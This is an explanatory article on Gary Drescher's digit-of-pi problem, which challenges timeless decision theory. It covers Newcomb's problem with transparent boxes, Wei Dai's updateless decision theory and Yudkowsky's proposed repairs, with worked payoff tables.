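# Drescher's digit-of-pi problem for timeless decision theory

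## The case and the flaw it exposes

Drescher's digit-of-pi problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real*, posted it to the discussion site LessWrong in February 2010, in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had outlined that theory on the same site the year before. In the problem, an agent stands in front of a transparent box with a million dollars in it. Whether the money is there depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, combined with a fact about pi that the agent cannot work out. Drescher argued that an agent following Yudkowsky's theory, as it then stood, must reason as though its choice settled the fact about pi, and therefore chooses wrongly.

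### Newcomb's problem and the transparent boxes

The case descends from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being that predicts choices with great accuracy (LessWrong writers usually call it Omega, Drescher "the predictor") sets out two boxes. The small box holds $1,000 in plain view, and the large, opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The agent knows that the predictor put the million in the large box if and only if it expected one-boxing, and that the contents can no longer change.

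Two-boxers point out that taking the small box as well adds $1,000, whatever the large box holds. One-boxers point out that agents who take only the large box almost always find $1 million in it, while agents who take both almost always leave with $1,000.

Drescher is a one-boxer. In a 2009 talk, "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation", he argued that an agent can have a choice about things it does not cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that its state a billion years ago had property P if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being up now. If he wants the ancient state to have had P, he need only raise his hand. Doing so doesn't change or cause anything in the past, but it would be odd for him to keep his hand down on the ground that nobody can change the past. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem who wants the million to be in the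 box need only take one box, because the predictor worked from a snapshot of a past state that determines the agent's choice.

The talk also covers a stranger version, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor simulates the agent seeing $1,000,000 in the large box. It then puts the million in the real box if the simulated agent takes only the large box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. Because the simulated box is always full, the predictor can decide whether to fill the real one without already knowing what it will decide. What the agent would do on seeing an empty box doesn't affect the decision. One reader of the 2010 post worried about an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million but only the large one on seeing it empty, which seemed to leave the predictor without a consistent move. Drescher replied that this agent gets an empty box and takes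 it alone, without breaking any rule.

Drescher would leave the $1,000 behind even when he can see the million in the large box. He reasons that if he were to take both boxes, the large one would be empty, although it is in fact full and cannot change. He admitted that the talk could not decisively argue for something so counter-intuitive. The argument relies on a relation he called "would be-if", which connects a possible act to what would be so if the agent did it, and he said he had no theory of it. David Lewis and Judea Pearl had formal accounts of such conditionals, but Drescher doubted that either was necessarily the right one for making choices.

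### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's proposal for the missing relation builds on the work of Pearl, a computer scientist who represents a situation as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. To calculate what would follow from an act, we remove the arrows leading into the act's node, set the node to the desired value, and recalculate only what lies downstream of it. This procedure is called graph surgery. Causal decision theory, the position of most two-boxers, amounts to surgery on the physical act. No arrow runs from that act to the contents of the large box, so the chance of a million dollars is the same whichever act the agent considers, and the agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000.

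Yudkowsky keeps the surgery but moves it to a different node. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, his 2009 outline, motivates the move with two calculators, both set to compute 123 × 456, one on its way to Mars and the other to Venus. Someone who inspected every part of both machines before launch would know all the physical causes they share, so by the ordinary rules for causal graphs, her remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of her remaining uncertainty about the other. But if she learns that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, she can conclude that the Venus calculator does too. Yudkowsky infers that the graph is missing a node that represents the result of 123 × 456 and has an arrow to each display. Her uncertainty about that node is logical uncertainty, meaning that the answer is already fixed but she has not computed it.

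An agent's own decision procedure is also a computation whose result the agent does not yet know. In timeless decision theory (TDT) the agent performs surgery on the node for that result. It picks the action A that maximises

Σ U(O) × P(C yields A □→ O | rest of the universe), summed over outcomes O,

where C is the agent's decision computation, U(O) is the value of outcome O, and the boxed arrow means "if it were so that …, it would be so that …". In Newcomb's problem the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both lie downstream of C, because, as LessWrong's entry on *timeless decision theory* explains, the predictor carries out the same abstract computation as the agent. When the agent supposes a different output for C, the forecast changes with it, and so do the contents of the box. The agent one-boxes.

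TDT also takes only the large box when it can see the money. Yudkowsky's second article of 2009, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, explains that an agent recalculates everything downstream of C, including what it has already observed. Its example is a traveller dying in the desert. A driver who can read people will take the traveller to town only if he expects to be paid $100 on arrival. Once in town, a traveller who follows TDT still pays, even though it knows it is already there, because it calculates that if it had decided otherwise the driver would have left it in the desert. With transparent boxes, TDT likewise calculates that if it had two-boxed the large box would have been empty, so it compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing. TDT and Drescher agree up to this point.

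The theory is weak on what else changes when C changes. In *Ingredients*, the agent treats its choice as determining the result of its own computation, every physical instance of that computation, and "other computations dependent on that logical computation". Yudkowsky conceded in the same article that he had not worked out how to draw graphs in which some computations depend on others or correlate with them uncertainly. Drescher wrote to ask him what "dependent" meant.

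According to Yudkowsky's answer, which Drescher's post reproduces, the other computation, X, depends on C if supposing that C has a particular output lets us infer something new about X's output, relative to our incomplete logical knowledge at that moment. He added that in the nice form of dependence, supposing each possible output of C lets us infer X's exact output. Looser connections would be harder to handle and might require probabilities over X's output.

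### Adding a digit of pi

Drescher keeps the transparent boxes and gives the predictor a second component. The first, D, is still an infallible simulator, which returns true if the agent one-boxes on seeing $1,000,000. The second, E, computes whether the *i*th digit of pi is zero, where *i* is an extremely large number that the predictor picks at random. The predictor tells the agent what *i* is, but the agent cannot calculate the digit and can only give E a probability of 0.1. The predictor then fills the large box if and only if exactly one of D and E is true (D xor E).

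| D: agent one-boxes on seeing $1M | E: digit is zero | D xor E | Large box | Agent's takings on seeing $1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | empty | none: it never sees $1M |
| true | false | true | full | $1,000,000 |
| false | true | true | full | $1,001,000 |
| false | false | false | empty | none: it never sees $1M |

Now the agent looks, and the large box is full. C is the computation that takes in everything the agent has observed, the million included, and returns a choice. An agent that follows TDT reasons like this:

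1. The large box is full, so exactly one of D and E is true.
2. Suppose C returns one-boxing. The simulator is infallible, so D is true, and therefore E is false.
3. Suppose C returns two-boxing. Then D is false, and therefore E is true.
4. By supposing an output of C, the agent has learned something about E that it did not know. By Yudkowsky's definition, E depends on C.
5. So when the agent performs surgery on C, it must change E to match.
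6. In the resulting calculation the digit is zero if the agent two-boxes and something else if it one-boxes. An agent that badly wants the digit to be zero, perhaps because of a large bet, takes both boxes.

The case clearly fits the definition, because each output of C gives an exact output for E. Yudkowsky called this form of dependence "nice".

The dependence arises only when the agent looks in the box. Before that, the probability of a zero digit is 0.1 whichever choice the agent supposes. Seeing the money need not make a zero more likely overall. If an agent beforehand gave itself even odds of one-boxing (the numbers are an illustration added to Drescher's case), the chance of a full box with a zero digit is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance of a full box with any other digit is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. After looking, the agent's probability for a zero is 0.05 / 0.50, which is still 0.1. But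 the observation ties the digit to the choice, so the probability of a zero becomes 1 on the supposition of two-boxing and 0 on the supposition of one-boxing. Yudkowsky's definition refers to whatever logical knowledge the agent has at the time, however the agent acquired it, so a connection learned by looking into a box counts as much as one the agent proved.

Drescher stated the problem in terms of an agent with a "strong enough preference" that E come out true, but the agent doesn't need any such preference to two-box. The arithmetic that shows this is also an addition to Drescher's case. If D and E both change along with C, they change in opposite directions, and the large box stays full in either event. Two-boxing then gives D false, E true and $1,001,000, while one-boxing gives D true, E false and $1,000,000. An agent that doesn't care whether the digit is zero therefore gets $1,000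 more by two-boxing. If *w* is the dollar value that the agent places on the digit being zero, it compares $1,001,000 + *w* with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes whenever *w* is greater than −$1,000. By this calculation, it would one-box only if it valued the digit *not* being zero at more than $1,000, and its reason for one-boxing would then be its preference about the digit.

The agent makes this mistake even without the wish about pi. The wish only makes the mistake easier to see, because the agent then takes a second box in order to make a digit zero. Some of Drescher's remarks in the discussion fit this reading. In explaining the case to a puzzled reader, he said that the algorithm leads him to two-box when he should one-box, and elsewhere he called two-boxing incorrect regardless of any preference about the digit. Some readers defended two-boxing. The digit also undoes TDT's reasoning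 about ordinary transparent boxes, where the agent one-boxed because, in its calculation, two-boxing emptied the large box. Once E shifts to compensate for every change in D, the large box never empties in the calculation, so the agent no longer has that reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### What one can infer and what would be so

According to Drescher, the definition of dependence is flawed because it picks out what an agent can *infer* from a supposed choice, while surgery on a graph is meant to show what *would be so* if the agent made that choice. The definition looks reasonable because the two very often coincide, but they differ for the digit of pi. Someone who watches an agent take both boxes, with the million in plain view, may rightly conclude that the digit is zero. It does not follow that pi would have had a different digit if a one-boxing agent had taken both boxes.

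A commenter named Laura thought the disagreement was about the word "depends". She pointed out that on Yudkowsky's definition, the acidity of water "depends" on a litmus test because the result lets us infer the acidity, and she saw no problem with that. Drescher answered that he was not relying on any everyday sense of the term. In TDT, if something "depends on" C, the agent must change it in its graph whenever it changes C. Laura's example supports his case, because an agent that reasoned this way about litmus paper would try to make water less acidic by choosing the colour of the strip.

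Drescher thought that finding a better definition for TDT was most of the problem, not a detail. In his view, the main purpose of a decision theory is to specify which facts an agent should hold fixed while it supposes a choice and which it should let vary. Causal decision theorists and their opponents agree about the physical facts of Newcomb's problem but disagree about whether the contents of the large box should be held fixed or allowed to vary. A theory that takes its list of dependent computations from elsewhere does not itself settle that disagreement.

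Drescher had raised a form of this worry in 2009. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, which began as Yudkowsky's reply to one of his comments, quotes him wondering whether TDT just postulates the favoured answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that whoever alters one instance of the computation must alter the others. Yudkowsky replied with the example of calculators on Mars and Venus that both compute 123 × 456. Anyone who wants correct beliefs about the calculators needs a node for the result, even when no choice is involved. Similarly, an agent that knows its own source code and the predictor's, but still finds its future choice correlated with the predictor's past act, needs a node above both the choice and the act.

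That is a fair answer for copies and simulations, but not for the digit. As Yudkowsky himself stated, the independence rule he used has an exception. Two unconnected variables may well correlate once somebody has observed an effect they share. The full box is a shared effect of D and E, so no extra node is needed to explain the link between the choice and the digit, and the calculators give no reason to change one along with the other. Yudkowsky defined dependence more broadly than his argument supported, and one of the repairs he later proposed starts from that mismatch.

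Drescher's 2009 comment also contained a much simpler example of an inference that an agent shouldn't use when choosing. An agent can take actions A1, A2 and so on, where each action's value equals its number. The agent considers A7 and correctly values it at 7. Then it considers A6: "Suppose I choose A6. I always choose the best action available, and I know that A7 is worth 7. So A6 must be worth at least 7." Each step follows given the supposition, but the conclusion is false because A6 is worth 6.

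Drescher's remedy at the time was a "metacircular" decision theory. The agent would first choose which facts to leave out when reasoning about its options, judging each selection by the outcome it led to, and would repeat this until the selection no longer changed what it did. Yudkowsky objected that the agent must already have some decision theory to judge the outcomes. An agent that began as a causal decision theorist at 7 a.m. could settle on a rule that uses TDT where its source code has a physical effect after 7 a.m. and causal reasoning for everything earlier, and it would find nothing to correct by its own standards. Drescher accepted that the proposal was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct".

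He also accepted that TDT avoids the mistake about A6. Surgery cuts the output of C off from everything that produced it, so the agent cannot reason backwards from a supposed choice to what must have made that choice the best one. Drescher had meant the example only to show that any theory of this kind has to specify what stays fixed. In the digit-of-pi problem, though, the agent can still make a similar inference after the surgery, from the supposed choice to the prediction, and from the prediction, by way of the full box, to the digit.

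## Judging the choice from before the box is seen

Drescher assumed that two-boxing is the wrong choice in his problem. Some readers didn't see why, and one thought a follower of TDT should simply accept two-boxing.

### Is two-boxing a mistake?

In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Drescher answered the doubters by imagining many trials, each with a different *i* and a different agent who badly wants its digit to be zero. About 10% of the agents who would one-box on seeing the million get a zero, and so do about 10% of those who would two-box, so neither kind of agent is more likely to get the digit it wants. But the one-boxers find the million whenever their digit is not zero, which is 90% of the time, while the two-boxers find it only when their digit is zero, which is 10% of the time.

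A commenter replied that the agent has already seen the million and should compare itself only with others who have seen it too. In a thousand trials with one-boxers, about 900 see a full box, and none of them has a zero digit. In a thousand trials with two-boxers, only about 100 see a full box, but all 100 have a zero digit, and each collects $1,001,000. An agent who sees the million and wants a zero would surely choose to be one of those two-boxers.

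The comment that said TDT should "bite the bullet" makes the same case without the odd wish about pi. Suppose the predictor's digit module flashes a green light when the digit is zero, and the agent very much wants to see the flash. The agent can be certain that the light will flash if it takes both boxes and stay dark if it takes one, so why would it take only one?

Drescher answered that two-boxing lets the agent join the lucky two-boxers only if the box would still have been full had it two-boxed, and he thought it would probably have been empty. He pointed out that the same question comes up with ordinary transparent boxes. His critic agreed that the agent should one-box there, but thought the digit made a difference. With an infallible predictor and no digit, nobody two-boxes and gets the million, so an agent can't choose to be such a person. In Drescher's version some people do, and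 they win more than anyone else.

This distinction is hard to maintain if the predictor can err. Suppose that the predictor in the ordinary transparent case makes a mistake once in a thousand trials. A few two-boxers now leave with $1,001,000, and by the critic's reasoning anyone who sees the million should take both boxes. One-boxing would then be right only with a predictor that never errs. Drescher's digit affects the payoffs just as an error rate of one in ten would, since a zero reverses the predictor's usual rule. Someone who would leave the $1,000 behind when facing a very good but fallible predictor has the same reason to do so here.

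None of this will persuade a causal decision theorist, but she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000, not for the light. Suppose taking the second box costs $1,000 instead of adding $1,000. The causal decision theorist now leaves it, because paying can't change the digit and gains her nothing. Drescher would leave it too. An evidential decision theorist would pay, because she chooses acts for the good news they bring. Accepting TDT's answer therefore means accepting that it can be worth paying for evidence that a digit of pi is zero, even though the payment has no effect on the digit. That position has defenders, but TDT was meant to avoid it.

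As far as money is concerned, the dispute is whether the agent should condition on the full box, that is, exclude cases where the box is empty from its calculation. Drescher's percentages cover everyone who enters the trials, while his critic's cover only those who find the million. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes rival decision theories in similar terms. Each calculates the expected utility of following a decision rule, but only some condition that calculation on the current observation.

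Both sides can agree about what to do beforehand. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent who can bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. But binding, as he describes it, turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. Drescher's trials show that one-boxing is the better plan. A critic can accept that and still ask why an agent that made no plan, and has a million dollars in front of it, should choose as if it had made one.

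### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, had already published a theory under which the agent should do that. The theory, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), appeared in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, about six months before Drescher's post. In UDT, the agent is a piece of code, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. It chooses by considering what would follow if S returned each possible output on that input.

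Wei Dai represents the world as a program that calls the agent's program, S, as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X receives Y, and the agent can trace what happens next. The choice also has logical consequences for any program that calls a different subroutine whose output always matches that of S. The agent can't work all of this out with certainty, so Wei Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that assigns probabilities to the ways the programs might run, given each possible output. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility. Wei Dai left open how the mathematical intuition subroutine would work.

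The agent never updates explicitly on what it sees. It may ignore programs that never call it with its present input and don't otherwise depend on its output, but it doesn't set their probability to zero and rescale the rest. Wei Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100; on tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the prediction is reliable. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 either way. So an agent that follows UDT pays, even when it has already seen the coin land heads and knows it will get nothing in return.

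The agent can still respond to evidence. In another example, it predicts the colours of balls as they come out of an urn, and the score rewards accurate probabilities. The best rule is to state the proportion of red balls remaining, which is what ordinary Bayesian updating would give. The agent's output can depend on its input in any way, but the agent doesn't use the input to discard possible worlds before comparing the outputs.

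### Wei Dai's program for the digit

In the discussion of Drescher's post, Wei Dai wrote out the digit-of-pi problem as a world program. To stand for the agent's strong preference, he added $1 billion to the payoff whenever the digit is zero. The program runs as follows:

1. Compute E, which is 1 if the *i*th digit of pi is zero and 0 otherwise.
2. Have Omega predict what S returns on the input "box contains $1M". Set D to 1 if the prediction is one-boxing and to 0 if it is two-boxing.
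3. If exactly one of D and E is 1, call S with "box contains $1M". Pay $1,000,000 for one-boxing or $1,001,000 for two-boxing, plus the $1 billion if E is 1.
4. Otherwise, call S with "box is empty". Pay nothing for one-boxing or $1,000 for two-boxing, plus the $1 billion if E is 1.

When the box is empty, S should obviously take the small one. That leaves the response to a full box:

| Response to a full box | Digit is zero (probability 0.1) | Any other digit (probability 0.9) | Expected total |
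|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Box empty: $1,000 + $1 billion | Box full: $1,000,000 | $100,900,100 |
| Two-box | Box full: $1,001,000 + $1 billion | Box empty: $1,000 | $100,101,000 |

One-boxing comes out ahead by $799,100. The wish adds $100 million to both totals, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. But the agent would switch to two-boxing if the probability of a zero rose above roughly one half, because the predictor would then fill the box more often for two-boxers than for one-boxers.

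The table also shows the critic's argument. Someone who conditions on the box being full rules out the two cells where it is empty. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,001,000. TDT makes the same comparison.

An agent that follows UDT keeps all four cells, so the digit stays independent of its choice. When S receives the input "box contains $1M", it doesn't use that input to work out what each output would lead to. As Wei Dai explained, it therefore still doesn't "know" that exactly one of D and E is true. This means it can infer the prediction D from a supposed choice but nothing about pi, so the probability of a zero is 0.1 in both rows.

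The empty-box cells belong in the calculation because Omega always simulates what S would do on seeing the million, even when the real box is empty. How the agent would respond to a full box therefore has consequences even when the agent never sees one.

Wei Dai's solution removes the premise that made the bad inference possible. It doesn't require a better definition of dependence, and it doesn't change the distinction between what one can infer and what would be true.

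### Drescher's second program

Drescher called the solution "very elegant" but thought the crucial step was how one writes the world program. He was willing to take the physical structure of the problem as given, but he questioned writing S in two places, once for Omega's prediction and once for the agent's real choice. By writing the same S in both places, one decides that the prediction varies with the choice, just as one does in TDT by drawing an arrow from the agent's computation to the predictor's. Without a precise rule for when to do this, he argued, UDT, like TDT, may take its favoured answer for granted.

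The rule might be easy to state if the two computations were the same physical state. But they may run on different hardware or use different algorithms, and they may give different outputs for inputs that don't arise in the problem. Drescher thought there was a lot of latitude in whether to treat two such computations as one.

To show what depends on this, he wrote a second program, P1. It is the same as Wei Dai's program, P, except that Omega's prediction uses a separate constant, S1, and the $1 billion wish is gone. (Drescher later said that the wish should also be removed from P, to make the two comparable.) In P1, changing the output of S doesn't change the prediction. Whenever the box is full, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, so the agent should two-box. S and S1 may well give the same answer. P1 implies only that they would have differed if S had given another answer, which, as Drescher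 observed, is exactly what a causal decision theorist believes about Newcomb's problem.

Drescher had a similar worry about inputs. Whoever writes the program decides which facts to give S as inputs and which to put in the program itself. Facts given as inputs can't influence S's view of what depends on what. The programmer's choice is decisive in the digit problem, because if the program includes the fact that the box is full, the agent again knows that exactly one of D and E is true. Drescher agreed that P was the correct program and P1 was not, but he wanted to know why.

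Wei Dai replied that S is a constant, the agent's actual code, and not a variable whose position the programmer can choose. A real AI of this kind would care about all possible world programs, and would find out which ones it was in by checking which of them call it with its present inputs. In a textbook problem, we assume that Omega has already given the agent good reason to believe its account of the rules. The full input to S therefore includes the agent's memories and Omega's explanations as well as the sight of the million. Some strange worlds also call S with exactly this input, such as one where the agent is a Boltzmann brain, a mind formed by chance, but they should carry very little weight.

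This is a fair answer to the worry about inputs. If everything the agent learns is an input, nobody has to sort the facts by hand, and the sight of the million is treated like any other input. The answer helps less with S1. Under the theory as Wei Dai first published it, a choice also affects any subroutine that always gives the same output as S. If S1 is such a subroutine and the agent can tell, it should suppose that the prediction changes with its choice, and it will one-box even in P1. P1 favours two-boxing only if the agent holds S1 fixed. Whether it does so depends on the mathematical intuition, the subroutine that now has to settle Drescher's question in place of the programmer. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that Wei Dai does not explain precisely how this works.

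Another commenter thought Drescher had misplaced the difficulty. The commenter argued that the world program is part of the problem's description, not its analysis, and that Wei Dai had only translated the English faithfully. On this view, two translations are equivalent if they give the same payoff for every possible output of S, and a sound theory must treat them alike. If the payoffs differ for any output, the English was underspecified.

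Drescher replied that P and P1 have the same causal structure and pay the same amount for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in what they would have paid if S had returned something else. He expected a decision theory to settle such counterfactuals itself, so he concluded that the solution was underspecified, though he allowed that one could say this of the problem instead.

The exchange ended with a commenter who found P1 incoherent as a model of Newcomb's problem. If S has to equal S1, and S1 is a fixed part of the world, then the player has no decision to make. If S can differ from S1, Omega has simulated somebody else. This is a good reason to reject P1 for anyone who already thinks of the choice as the output of a shared computation. A causal decision theorist would answer that Omega did simulate somebody else, an earlier process that happens to match the player perfectly,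 and that the player is free to differ from it in the only sense that matters for choosing. Choosing between the two programs therefore raises the same disagreement as Newcomb's problem. It doesn't raise the disagreement about the digit, because both programs compute E without using S.

### The revision of February 2010

Wei Dai revised UDT later the same month, in a post of 19 February 2010 titled *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. As first defined, the theory takes the input that the agent has received and looks for the best output for that input. The revised version, UDT1.1, looks for the best rule covering all inputs at once. McAllister sets it out formally. For every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

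EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, H) × U(H), summed over histories H,

where H is a way that the world programs might run, M(*f*, H) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to H if the agent implements *f*, and U(H) is the value of that history. The agent finds the best mapping before it considers any input. Then, on receiving X, it returns whatever that mapping assigns to X.

There is no good evidence that Drescher's problem prompted this change. The revision is not on the list of later posts that link to Drescher's, and Wei Dai gave a different reason for it. He had often described UDT as searching for the best complete function, and had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would give the same result. Then he found an apparent counter-example, a coordination game in which two copies of an agent receive different inputs and do well only if they return different outputs.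 A copy that considers only its own input cannot determine which copy should return which output.

Drescher's problem has no such difficulty. The agent can take one box or both when it sees that the large box is full, and likewise when it sees that it is empty, so there are four possible rules. With the $1 billion wish included, one-boxing on a full box is worth $100,900,100 if the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty, and $100,900,000 if it doesn't. Two-boxing on a full box is worth $100,101,000 and $100,100,100 in the same two cases. One-boxing on a full box is therefore worth more whatever the agent does with an empty one, so the original theory and the revised one give the same answer.

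Choosing a whole rule would not have been enough to fix TDT either. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy-selection" because an agent that selects a policy while still conditioning on its observations does not get the desired effect. In Drescher's problem, such an agent could compare all four rules, exclude every case with an empty box, and still take both boxes.

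The solution therefore requires the agent to set aside something it can see, which critics of this family of theories find hard to accept. Schwarz objects to functional decision theory, a later theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on these grounds, using a case where the million is in full view. You can see that the money is there, yet the theory treats this as irrelevant and has you consider what would be in the box if the theory recommended one act or the other. An agent that follows UDT in Drescher's problem likewise sets aside what it sees, and gives up $1,000 because of empty boxes that it knows it isn't facing.

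## Yudkowsky's attempts to repair the theory

Yudkowsky looked for a repair that would let the agent keep using what it observes. In the discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, he acknowledged that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to complete it. One was to work out which mathematical facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical facts differently depending on whether the agent learns them by observation or by proof. His suggestions were tentative, and he changed some details as Drescher questioned him.

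### A graph of mathematical facts

The first route requires a directed acyclic graph of mathematics, in which arrows would run from each fact to the facts it helps make true and no chain of arrows would lead back to its starting point. An agent could then perform surgery on C and change only the mathematical facts downstream. In Drescher's problem, arrows would run from D and from E to the statement "exactly one of D and E is true". A different choice would change D and the compound statement, but not the digit.

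Those arrows match intuition, but they don't follow from logic alone. Anyone who knows two of the three statements' truth values can calculate the third, so E is the xor of D and the compound statement just as much as the compound statement is the xor of D and E. Yudkowsky himself wrote that D is as constant as the other two, and that changing any of them makes the model equally inconsistent.

Drescher asked whether "makes true" meant "logically implies", and if so, why the graph would be acyclic. Equivalent statements imply each other, so the arrows between them would form a cycle. He softened this objection in an edit, saying that applying Pearl's algorithm to an agent's probabilities for mathematical statements might produce an acyclic graph. That could help here, although nobody in the discussion worked it through. Before the agent looks, D and E are independent, but each is normally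 correlated with the compound statement. Applying Pearl's methods to this pattern gives arrows from D and E into the compound statement, as Yudkowsky wanted.

Drescher also doubted that counterfactuals were coherent for mathematics in general, though he could make sense of them for events governed by certain kinds of physical law. One commenter pointed out that any statement follows from a contradiction, so we can learn nothing from the graph if we suppose a mathematical truth to be false. Another expected the graph to be infinite for most interesting theories, and saw no satisfactory way to define surgery on it.

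Yudkowsky partly answers the worry about contradictions in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper that the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published in 2010. He argues that an agent considering its own decision is in a similar position to mathematicians who reasoned usefully about what the Taniyama conjecture implied before they knew whether it was true. All but one of the outputs the agent considers are logically impossible, but it doesn't yet know which ones, so it can suppose each of them without a visible contradiction. This explains how an agent can suppose a different choice, but not whether it should change the digit or the contents of the box to match.

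Drescher's last objection applies even if the graph can be built. If we had a reliable method for mathematical counterfactuals, we could describe the whole problem mathematically and use the method to determine directly whether one-boxing would lead to a million dollars. It is unclear why we would instead use it only to find the computations that depend on C, then return to a causal graph for everything else. Wei Dai said this was basically his approach in UDT. Looking back later, he still couldn't see why TDT needed its extra machinery, since a general method for mathematical counterfactuals seemed both necessary and sufficient. So if the first route succeeded, there would be little reason to keep the rest of TDT.

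### The full box as a physical effect

Yudkowsky's second approach starts from how the agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true. The agent learned this by looking at a box whose contents it believes are correlated with the two computations, not by proving it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to represent the full box, F, as a physical event with arrows from D and E.

Surgery follows such arrows only forwards, but logical implication has no preferred direction, because "if not A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then A".

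Yudkowsky divided the agent's uncertainty into two layers. The lower layer holds mathematical knowledge, where inferences run in every direction. The upper layer is an ordinary causal graph of physical events. To suppose a different choice, the agent changes C, draws the mathematical conclusions that follow, and then carries the changes along the causal arrows. The result depends on where the agent records its observation that the box is full. If it records this in the mathematical layer, as the statement "D xor E", then changing D forces a change to E, and TDT makes its original mistake. If it leaves the observation in the causal layer, changing D changes F, and E stays the same.

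Yudkowsky eventually gave Drescher a version in which a logical link connects C to D, because the simulator computes the agent's own decision. Causal arrows run from D to the simulator's physical output, from E to the digit module's physical output, and from both outputs to F. When the agent supposes that it two-boxes, the simulator's output changes but the digit module's doesn't, so the box may be empty in the calculation even though the agent sees that it is full. TDT therefore again has the reason it had with ordinary transparent boxes to leave the $1,000 behind.

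### The paper marked "Defect"

To make this a general rule, Yudkowsky proposed that whenever D finishes computing somewhere in the agent's physical model of the world, the agent should "draw a physical/causal boundary around that finished computation". Causal arrows then lead from the result to anything it influences. His reasoning was that for D to control some other fact X, the two must be correlated in a way that doesn't involve anyone having already computed D. Without this condition, he said, D would be correlated with the price of fish or the weather "via the magic of xor". For example, if Omega computed D, looked out of the window, and truthfully announced that exactly one of D and "it is raining" was true, an agent using the original definition of dependence would try to choose the weather.

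Yudkowsky thought the rule looked a bit ad hoc, but found that it also solved another problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose Omega tells an agent that the agent will make the same decision as the other player, Agent X. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent should cooperate, because X might be only a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Omega may have worked out what the agent would do and found that it matched the paper. If so, cooperating wouldn't change the paper.

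Under the rule, the agent holds X fixed and defects, because its computation and X each affected Omega's comparison separately. The agent might instead examine its own code and X's code and see that they must return the same output, without knowing what that output is. Nobody has then had to run the computation to establish the link, so the agent lets X's decision vary with its own and has a reason to cooperate.

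Some later commenters disagreed about the paper. One argued that Omega's statement leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection as possible outcomes, so the agent should cooperate, whatever the reason for the match. Another made the more modest point that an agent that doesn't know what X is should remember that X might be a copy of it. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's rule, since an agent can weigh the chance that X is a copy against the chance that it is a piece of paper. The first argument is incompatible with the rule, and it also implies two-boxing in Drescher's problem, where the full box likewise leaves only two combinations of choice and digit. A third commenter made the comparison with pi, pointing out that if Omega says your answer will match the *N*th digit of pi, you still don't get to choose the digit.

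### What probability to give the digit

Yudkowsky said that E should stay unchanged but not what probability the agent should give it. The calculation below is an addition to the discussion. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the digit is zero, and assume that the agent takes the small box whenever the large one is empty. Then:

- one-boxing on a full box is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + $1,000 × *q*;
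- two-boxing on a full box is worth $1,001,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *q*).

As in Wei Dai's program, one-boxing is better as long as *q* is below 999/1,999, or roughly one half, and any wish about pi has no effect on the choice.

If the agent keeps the prior of 0.1, it therefore one-boxes. But an agent that can see a full box might first update its probability for the digit and only then perform the surgery. Pearl's own method for counterfactuals works in this order. The result then depends on *p*, the probability that the agent gave to one-boxing before it looked:

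*q* = 0.1(1 − *p*) / [0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.9*p*]

| Probability of one-boxing before looking (*p*) | Probability of a zero after looking (*q*) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.012 | $987,817 | $13,195 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $900,100 | $101,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | $500,500 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.917 | $84,250 | $917,667 |

The agent one-boxes only if it thought beforehand that it had more than about a 10% chance of doing so. An agent that was almost sure it would two-box takes the full box as a sign that the digit is zero, in which case two-boxing fills the box, so it two-boxes. An agent that was almost sure it would one-box takes the full box as a sign that the digit is not zero, and one-boxes. Each expectation confirms itself, so redrawing the arrows doesn't guarantee the answer Drescher wanted. To guarantee it, the agent must also either keep its probability for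 the digit at the prior or already be inclined to one-box when it comes to the box.

Yudkowsky's reply included a related case in which no expectation is self-confirming. An agent must pick red or green, and learns that a simulation of it, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour the agent settles on, it infers that the other would have been better. Yudkowsky thought this problem should stay unsolvable. Drescher thought the choice was a toss-up, because both colours have equally low utility given the available information.

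### Drescher's objections to the second route

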